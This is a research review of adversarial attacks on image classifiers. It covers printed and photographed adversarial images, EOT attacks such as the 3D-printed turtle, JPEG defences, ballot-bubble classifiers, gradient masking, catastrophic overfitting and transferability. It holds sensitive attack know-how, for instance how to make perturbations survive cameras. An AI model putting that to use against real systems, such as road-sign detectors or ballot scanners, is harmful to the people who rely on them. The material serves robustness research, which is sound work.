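Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the single-step method, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. They printed clean and adversarial pictures in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page but didn't control the distance or angle. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to correct the perspective and cut out every picture at its original size. If the program missed a corner, they discarded the whole photograph, and they typically lost 3% to 6% of the images this way.

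Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 pictures, a random sample and a prefiltered set. The prefiltered set represents an attacker who can choose what to print. It contained only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and mislabelled after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its answer and the true label outside its top five.

| Attack | Budget ε | Destruction rate, random set | Destruction rate, prefiltered set | Random set: correct under attack, on screen | Random set: correct under attack, photographed |
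|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Single-step | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Single-step | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 33.3% | 52.9% |
| Single-step | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% | 12.7% | 48.0% |
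| Basic iterative | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% | 28.4% | 62.6% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% | 9.8% | 75.8% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% | 20.6% | 68.6% |

Single-step images survived most often at every perturbation size and in both image sets. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was the strongest on screen, leaving 1% of the pictures correctly labelled, but the weakest on paper, leaving 60%. The single-step attack was no weaker overall on paper than on screen, because the camera caused about as many new errors as it removed.

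Its advantage over the basic iterative method is less certain. At ε = 8 the two attacks left almost the same share of photographs correctly labelled, and at ε = 4 the iterative method did slightly better. Each destruction rate for a random set was calculated from only about 35 to 80 successful adversarial images. The gaps at ε = 2 and 4 could therefore be due to chance, though the 28-point gap at ε = 16 is unlikely to be.

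To find out which part of the process destroyed the adversarial images, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler changes by computer to 1,000 ImageNet pictures attacked at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the single-step and basic iterative images and under 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods, but none of them destroyed every image. The attacks ranked in the same order as they had with the photographs. As a demonstration, the researchers also showed a few printed images to a phone app that ran a different network. The app mislabelled them, but the researchers did not measure a success rate.

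### Why the single-step images lasted longer

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on adjusting many pixels together in subtle ways, and that printing and photographing disturb these adjustments. The two-pixel example in which the loss rises by $2a + b - 3ab$ shows how this could happen. At the iterative attack's end point, (1, −1), the product term $-3ab$ contributes 3 of the 4 units of extra loss. A blur that averages the two changes turns (1, −1) into (0, 0) and removes all the extra loss.

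For the single-step attack, prefiltered images, which fooled the network confidently, survived better than randomly chosen ones. Unexpectedly, prefiltered images from both iterative methods lost their wrong labels more often than random ones at every perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues infer that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through adjustments too subtle to survive being photographed.

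The filter also changed which pictures were in the test. In the basic iterative method's prefiltered sets, the network labelled 89% to 94% of the clean photographs correctly, compared with 64% to 73% in the method's random sets. A network may be more likely to return to the correct label for pictures it recognises easily once something weakens the perturbation.

The same problem affects the comparison between attacks. The single-step attack fools the network on fewer pictures, presumably those it was least sure about. In the prefiltered sets for this attack, the network labelled only 77% to 89% of the clean photographs correctly, compared with 92% to 96% for the least-likely-class attack. Some of the single-step images counted as surviving are therefore pictures that the network would have mislabelled once photographed, even without the attack. A fairer test would use only pictures on which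 both attacks had fooled the network.

The perturbations may also have differed in size. A single step uses nearly the whole budget, while iterative attacks do not always end at the limit. Size affects the destruction rate: raising ε from 2 to 16 cut the single-step rate in the random sets from 61% to 12.5%. If the iterative perturbations at ε = 16 were effectively half the allowed size, they should be compared with single-step ones at ε = 8. The rates would then be 40% for the iterative images and 33% for the single-step ones, which is hardly a difference with so few pictures. Size is a less likely explanation for the prefiltered results, where the destruction rate was 32% for single-step images at ε = 4 and 60% for basic iterative ones at ε = 16.

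The experiment also did not measure how far past the decision boundary each image lay. The confidence threshold in the prefiltered sets makes it unlikely that the iterative images had only just crossed the boundary, but an image classified with high probability can still lie close to it. The least-likely-class attack differs from the single-step attack in both its target and its number of steps, so only the basic iterative method gives a direct comparison between one step and many.

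### Stop signs at two distances

The photographs in this experiment all showed the page from roughly the same viewpoint, whereas a camera in a moving car photographs a road sign at many sizes and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement makes most attacks harmless. They took pictures of stop signs from a car and attacked 100 of them using YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, and another 30 using a traffic-sign classifier. They set a very large budget, 51 on the 0–255 scale, to make the attacks more likely to work. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

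| Network used to make the image | Attack | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | Single-step | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO detector | Basic iterative | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Sign classifier | Single-step | 70% | 22% |
| Sign classifier | Basic iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Five of the six destruction rates rose with distance. The exception was the single-step attack on the classifier, which worked much better from further away. Lu and colleagues think this is because its pattern was coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up at 1.5 metres. On their account, each perturbation works best at one particular distance. At 0.5 metres, the iterative images made on YOLO were the hardest to destroy, the opposite of the ranking on Inception v3, so single-step images do not always survive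 better.

These percentages come from small samples. YOLO detected only 65% of the unaltered signs at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. The published rates are consistent with counting only signs whose unaltered print YOLO detected at the same distance, which would leave 65 and 28 signs in the upper half of the table and 20 and 9 in the lower half. According to the paper's caption, the images generated using the sign classifier were also tested on YOLO. If so, the lower half tests both whether a perturbation survives the camera and whether it transfers to another network.

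For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector twice a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. Their evidence on viewing angle came from only one altered sign, which the detector labelled "toilet" from one angle about 20 centimetres away. They concluded that a car could correct an occasional misreading by going with the majority of frames, but left open whether someone could build an image that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

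### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, first released in 2017, showed that one can. The attacks that Lu and colleagues tested look for a perturbation that works on one exact grid of pixels. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for one that works on average over a range of views. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of changes, such as rotations, shifts and changes of lighting, and solves

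$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

Here $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people. The constant λ sets the penalty for visible differences. At every step, the attack draws a new set of random changes, applies each one to the current image, computes the gradient through each change and updates the image using the average gradient.

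Suppose two pixels can change by amounts $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the image becomes adversarial once the loss has risen by 1. Let the rise be $2a + b$ from close up and $2a - 3b$ from further away. An attack computed only for the close view sets $(a, b)$ to (1, 1), which raises the loss by 3 from close up but lowers it by 1 from further away, so the attack fails there. EOT maximizes the average rise over the two views, $2a - b$, so it sets $(a, b)$ to (1, −1), which raises the loss by 1 from close up and 5 from further away. The image is now adversarial from both distances, but only just from close up. This is why a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

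Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target labels. They tested each altered picture on Inception v3 under 1,000 random combinations of rotation up to 22.5° either way, rescaling, shifting, lighting and noise. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same changes, it labeled the unaltered pictures correctly 70% of the time.

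They then computed colour patterns for ten virtual 3D objects, using 20 target labels for each object. Seen from random angles, the objects received the target label 83.4% of the time on average, although results varied widely between objects. They also 3D-printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and "baseball" in 10%. Unaltered prints of both objects got the correct label every time. The printer reproduced colours poorly, but random colour errors were among the changes the attack was designed to withstand.

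All these images came from a targeted attack with many steps, the kind whose images had survived least often in the 2016 photographs. An image's fragility therefore depends on what the attacker optimises for, and neither targeting nor taking many steps makes it fragile. The OptMargin attack by He and colleagues had already shown the same for random noise.

However, EOT sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbations, and some are noticeable. By the paper's measure, those on the 3D objects were about a hundred times as large as those on the flat pictures. The resulting images are also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of views, which included very little change in distance. The simulated camera was between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the 3D objects, and the flat pictures varied in scale by a factor of about 1.6, whereas the two distances in the stop-sign test differed by a factor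 of three. Athalye and colleagues therefore answered the general question but did not show that an altered stop sign could fool a detector throughout a car's approach.

### Compression after, during and before the attack

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison of single-step and iterative attacks under JPEG compression, because it tests both on the same pictures. The pictures come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The attacked networks are a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The table gives the share of pictures that each network mislabelled at a budget of 8/255, with JPEG at the low quality setting of 25.

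| Network | Attack | No compression | JPEG, ignored by the attack | JPEG, included in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single-step | 7.1% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Iterative | 96.0% | 1.5% | 79.0% |
| Vision transformer | Single-step | 16.9% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Vision transformer | Iterative | 99.4% | 43.5% | 95.9% |

On both networks, JPEG compression removed a larger share of the iterative attack's errors than of the other attack's, which matches the 2016 pattern. But on the vision transformer, the iterative attack had succeeded so much more often before compression that it still caused nearly four times as many errors afterward. An attacker who has to alter every picture would therefore choose the iterative attack. Most of the protection from JPEG disappeared when the attack computed its gradients through the compression step.

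Later that year, members of the same team tested stronger attacks on the full range of ImageNet classes. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-50 protected by JPEG compression classified 70% of clean pictures correctly and 61% under an iterative attack that did not account for the compression, again at 8/255. When the attack used gradients from a second network trained to imitate JPEG, accuracy fell to 0.24%. The vision transformer's accuracy was only 15% even when the attack did not account for JPEG.

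Compressing a picture 50 times in a row hindered attacks mainly by making their gradients useless. Accuracy stayed at 68% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds but dropped to 7% when it computed them through only one. Learned compressors that fill in realistic detail were harder to overcome. With one of these, a ResNet-50 kept 24% accuracy against ten attack steps but only 6% against 400.

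Compressing a picture can also make it easier to attack afterwards. Evans, Jandu and colleagues tested this in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) by perturbing pictures after compressing them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, a single-step attack left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones. They argue that compression shrinks the region of correctly labelled images around a picture. Their two-dimensional maps support this, but their theoretical argument doesn't, because it presents a lower limit on the distance to the boundary as an upper limit. Part of the gap between the two accuracies may also arise because compression lowers accuracy even without an attack.

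In ordinary use, compression usually comes after the attack and is mild. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light JPEG compression slightly weakened attacks on programs that try to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, but the programs still generally misclassified the altered fakes.

### Paper again

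Printing remains harder to model than JPEG. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital adversarial patches, which are visible stickers, with photographs of their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed. But two consecutive photographs from one of the cameras differed in 90% of their pixels, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper concludes that attackers must optimise with real prints and cameras. The printed turtle is a counterexample, because its makers designed the pattern entirely on a computer with only a rough model of the printer.

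*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested an attack that made no allowance for printing. It used six classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. With a budget of 16/255, a strong iterative attack made all six read 500 empty bubbles as filled when the images stayed on the computer. After laser printing and scanning, the share of bubbles that the classifiers read correctly ranged from all to none:

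| Classifier | Correct after printing and scanning |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 96.2% |
| Twins (transformer) | 84.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 13.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% |

Some of this recovery is due to a denoising network, which the researchers placed in front of the classifiers because laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots. The attack also did not account for the denoiser, so an attacker who accounted for it might do better.

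The printed images still fooled two of the six classifiers. The perturbations for those two also looked largest to the researchers, although all six attacks had the same budget. One of the two, the support vector machine, is linear, so an iterative attack on it should produce the same image as a single full-sized step. Both observations fit the idea that the single-step images of 2016 survived partly because they used more of their budget. But the support vector machine was also the least accurate of the six on clean bubbles, and may have been easier to fool for that reason alone.

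## Why can a model resist single-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones?

Adversarial training takes the least computation with single-step attacks, which need only one extra gradient per image. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet this way in 2016. Half of the images in every training batch were moved one step towards the least likely class. The perturbation budget varied at random up to 16, because networks trained at a single budget became robust only to that budget.

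The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's top-ranked answer was correct. All the attacks used the weights of the network being tested.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single step towards the least likely class, ε = 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least likely class, ε = 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

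Training on single-step adversarial images restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the single-step attack, but almost none of the accuracy lost to iterative ones. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative images, but it didn't help, and they suspected that they needed much larger networks.

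### Label leaking

A network trained and tested on images from the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label, classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of clean ones. The attack therefore improved the network's accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. An attack that moves an image away from its true label has to use that label, and a single step turns the label into a simple, predictable pattern. In the four-pixel example with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), the sign step adds the pattern (−, +, −, +) to every cat image and the opposite pattern to every dog image. A network that learns to detect these patterns can give the right label without recognising the animal.

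Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested on single-step attacks toward the least likely class had 72.0% accuracy on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Labels had also leaked in the older MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but at most 79 out of 10,000, too few to notice among the network's many errors on attacked digits. Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that use the network's top prediction instead of the true label.

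Label leaking can't explain the 73.9% in the table, since that attack never used the true label.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the reason in what the training rewards. Ideally, adversarial training would choose weights θ that minimise the worst loss within the budget,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(X+\delta,\, y_{true};\, \theta)\Big].$$

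Single-step training replaces the inner maximum, which is the highest loss within the perturbation budget, with the loss at the one point a single step reaches. Training can reduce that loss either by making the network robust to every perturbation in the budget or by making its gradient such a poor guide that the step ends somewhere harmless.

Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second outcome in the network from the 2016 study. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

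Gradient masking can let a model resist single-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones. The gradient becomes useless to an attacker, but the decision boundary stays about as close as before. Tramèr and colleagues mapped the loss around individual images and found that it curved sharply very close to each image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further out.

A two-pixel example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the pixels change by $a$ and $b$, each between −16 and 16, and let the wrong label's score lead the correct label's by

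$$s = -4 + 0.3a + 0.2b - 0.6\,a\,e^{-(a^2+b^2)/4}.$$

The classifier errs when $s$ is positive, and its loss is $\ln(1+e^s)$. The last term of $s$ creates the masking and fades away within about four units of the original picture. Without it, $s$ at the original would rise at a rate of 0.3 with the first pixel and 0.2 with the second, so the attacker should increase both. The term changes the first rate to −0.3, which leaves the gradient's length the same but gives it the wrong sign for the first pixel.

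| Change to each pixel | Unmasked model, along its gradient signs (+, +) | Masked model, along its gradient signs (−, +) | Masked model, along (+, +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.693 |
| 16 | 4.018 | 0.004 | 4.018 |

The loss rises over the first unit along the masked model's own gradient, then drops below its starting value by the second and keeps falling. A full single step therefore makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. But if both pixels increase together, the input reaches the decision boundary after 8 units in both the masked and unmasked models.

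An iterative attack with steps of one unit goes wrong only on its first step, which takes it to (−1, 1). Both slopes are positive there, so it then climbs to (16, 16).

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the picture, an attacker can leave that area before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a random step of size α:

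$$X' = X + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad X^{adv} = X' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'} J(X', y_{true})\big).$$

The attack still computes only one gradient. With α at half the budget, the random step in the two-pixel example leads to one of four points, (±8, ±8). Both slopes are positive at all four, so the attack ends at (16, 16), (16, 0), (0, 16) or (0, 0). The first two fool the classifier, so the attack works half the time. An attack with two gradient steps of 8 goes to (−8, 8) and then to (0, 16), which doesn't fool the classifier.

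The results on real networks were similar. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet test pictures with a budget of about 16, using the least-likely-class version of each attack.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
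| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding a random step before the gradient step more than doubled the error rate and worked better than taking two gradient steps. The masking was weaker in Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps still worked better. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, which suggests that the loss is somewhat rough near images even without adversarial training.

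Masking also distorts estimates of how many adversarial directions an image has. Tramèr and colleagues looked for orthogonal directions aligned with the gradient of the adversarially trained Inception v3, and found none for about 80% of images at perturbation budgets of 10 and above. For most of the remaining images, they found at least 90, out of a maximum of 100. A gradient-based count can therefore be zero for an image even when an iterative attack on it succeeds.

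To prevent masking, Tramèr and colleagues added training images computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network could not influence. This method, ensemble adversarial training, raised the single step's share of the iterative attack's loss on Inception v3 from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on the version. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one. Yet iterative attacks on the new networks' own weights succeeded about as often as before. The gradient had become more informative, but the network was no more robust to an attacker who followed it for many steps. (The method was meant for attacks transferred from other models, and there it did help.)

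### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on images from the random-start attack did not at first protect models against iterative attacks. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way correctly classified over 90% of such images, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results with a small change, drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole budget and taking a larger gradient step. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, against a test attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

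| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two zeros come from networks that had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under iterative attack collapsed within a couple of passes through the data, but they still resisted the single-step attack used for training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack rather than the images, and fails against iterative attacks even on its own training images. The researchers could detect the collapse by running a five-step attack on a single batch and stop training there,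 but the network then had poor accuracy on unaltered images.

They suggested that the random start works by adding variety. A plain sign step changes every pixel by the full budget, so training never includes smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every pixel change pushed out to the full budget. The network still scored 50.6% under iterative attack, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was evidently not what mattered.

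Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, because the random and gradient steps partly cancel and clipping removes the excess. For a picture with $d$ pixel values, they calculated its root-mean-square length as

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With a gradient step of α = 10 and a budget of ε = 8, in units of 1/255, random-start training is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 7.1. With early stopping, a network trained with a plain step of about that size, 7/255, and no random start scored 45.4% under iterative attack, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain step of 8/255. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the slope at the picture is a good guide. The protection is limited, since random-start training still fell to 0% at a budget of 10/255.

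During the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there. In one CIFAR-10 run, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch (one pass through the training data) as gradient masking appeared. Accuracy under iterative attack fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

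They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplified fine noise, so tiny changes to the picture switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to a single filter in deep networks, so they added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. This penalty, GradAlign, prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain single-step training.

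### Recent work on the cause and the cure

Researchers have since proposed many fixes that need less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups them into random starts, regularisers such as GradAlign, and step sizes that adapt during training. They agree less about the cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in too few pixels, and adapts the norm used for the attack step accordingly. This prevented the collapse at 8/255 without random noise, with 1.02 times the computation of plain single-step training. But the version with the highest reported accuracy did use a noisy start and an extra loss term.

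*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. On this view, the network comes to rely on the attack's pattern instead of the picture's content. The explanation for label leaking is similar.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeatedly saved the network's weights and their running average during a plain single-step adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under attack stayed at 44% to 46% throughout.

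Pan then moved the model's weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but the model lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy. Pan concludes that training hardly pushes the weights back once they start to drift this way. This fits the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described, and suggests that no barrier in the training loss separates them.

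To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out pictures falls more than 8 points below its best value. Without the resets, a more elaborate single-step method had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With them, none of the four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy was 50.45%. The strongest multi-step method in the comparison reached 50.49% and took about twice as long to train. Most of the other results came from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a common protocol for comparing fast training methods that Pan also helped write.

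Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also did not work for plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. That leaves the explanation incomplete, because something must be pushing the weights during plain single-step training, which is where Pan measured the collapse.

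### How researchers measure robustness now

Even an attack with several gradient steps can overstate a model's robustness. Pan found that a network partway through collapse scored 86% under a three-step attack but failed against ten steps. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three follow the gradient, while the fourth, the Square attack, relies on querying the model, so masking the gradient alone does not stop it. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists the AutoAttack score alongside the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

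The best CIFAR-10 entry at a budget of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench record for attacked pictures is only 42.66%.

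AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the model lowered this to 73.10%. The adapted attack replaced a troublesome component with a smoother substitute when computing gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still called the model the most robust and quoted the higher figure.

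Typical results are much lower than the records. Bunzel's averages are 53.4% for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models and, at half the budget, 46.7% for 30 ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models also lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

### Failed attacks and the distance to the boundary

A successful attack proves that the decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget, but a failed single-step attack proves only that the model correctly classifies the image at the end of that step. The step may have gone in the wrong direction, or it may have crossed an adversarial region and left it. If the loss of a two-label classifier were linear throughout the budget, a failed step would rule out every other perturbation within it, but low gradient alignment shows that the loss can be far from linear. A failed iterative attack is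 better evidence of robustness, but not proof. Only a certified method, such as the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary.

In the 2016 results, the adversarially trained network scored 73.5%, 74.0%, 74.5% and 73.9% against single-step attacks with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. This was a warning sign, because every perturbation allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at 16, so an attack that used its budget well should have become stronger. The iterative least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy to 29.1% at a budget of 2. For at least about 45% of the images, a single step of 16 therefore failed even though a perturbation no more than an eighth as large could cause a misclassification.

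## Do single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones?

Training on single-step images left Inception v3 vulnerable to iterative attacks, but an attacker without the network's weights has to rely on transfer. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that iterative images transferred less often than single-step ones. They concluded that single-step attacks are best for fooling a model from outside, and that models get some indirect protection because iterative images transfer poorly. This result depends on the attacks' settings and on how one counts a success, though later papers often repeat it as a general rule.

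### The 2016 tables

The experiment used 1,000 random ImageNet test images and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The four networks were two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. Each network served as the source for attacks on the other three. The table shows how attacks transferred from one ordinary copy of Inception v3 to the other. A top-1 error means the network's first answer is wrong, and a top-5 error means the true label is not among its top five answers.

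| | Single-step | Basic iterative | Iterative least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Transferred error rate, top-1 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Transfer rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Transferred error rate, top-5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Source model's own error rate, top-1 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Source model's own error rate, top-5 | 46% | 76% | 94% |

The 13% for the least-likely-class attack does not isolate the effect of iteration because, as in the photograph experiment, this attack differs from the single-step one in its target as well as its number of steps. A fair test would compare it with a single step towards the same label, which the transfer tables do not include. The 13% also counts any wrong answer from the target model, so it is not a targeted success rate.

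The basic iterative method trails the single-step attack by ten points in the transfer rate but by only one point in the transferred error rate. With 1,000 images, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The two rates disagree because the transfer rate counts only pictures on which the attack fooled the source. If the 22% or so of pictures that Inception v3 gets wrong without an attack stay mislabelled under attack, the single-step method newly fooled the source on about 43% of all pictures, and the basic iterative method on about 56%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates gives the share of all pictures on which the attack newly fooled the source and the target also erred, which is 24% for the single-step attack and 26% for the iterative one. The iterative attack transferred on about as many pictures, but its transfer rate is lower because it fooled the source more often.

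The stronger attack's extra successes were probably also on harder pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 pictures lie close to the decision boundary in both networks and the other 600 lie further away. A weak attack fools the source on the 400 close pictures and the target on 240 of those, so its transfer rate is 60%. A stronger attack fools the source on all 1,000 pictures and the target on the same 240 plus 180 of the others. Its transfer rate is only 42%, even though it fools the target on more pictures.

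This selection effect does not explain the whole result. The transferred error rate is measured without that filter, and the single-step attack had the higher rate in all twelve source-target pairs, by one to ten points. The gap is wider for top-5 error. On the source model, the iterative attack pushed the true label out of the top five 76% of the time, compared with 46% for the single-step attack, but on the second network it did so only 17% of the time, compared with 28%. So single-step images did transfer better between these four networks, though the advantage was much smaller than in the headline figures.

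### Five large steps

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, got the opposite result in most of their tests. They used six ImageNet networks from three families (ResNet, DenseNet and VGG) and 5,000 pictures that all the networks labelled correctly, so every error came from the attack. They measured success as a share of all attacked pictures, so the success rate on the source network could not distort the comparison. The perturbation budget was 15, and the iterative attack took five steps of size 5.

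| Source → target | Single step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-18 → DenseNet-121 | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 → DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |

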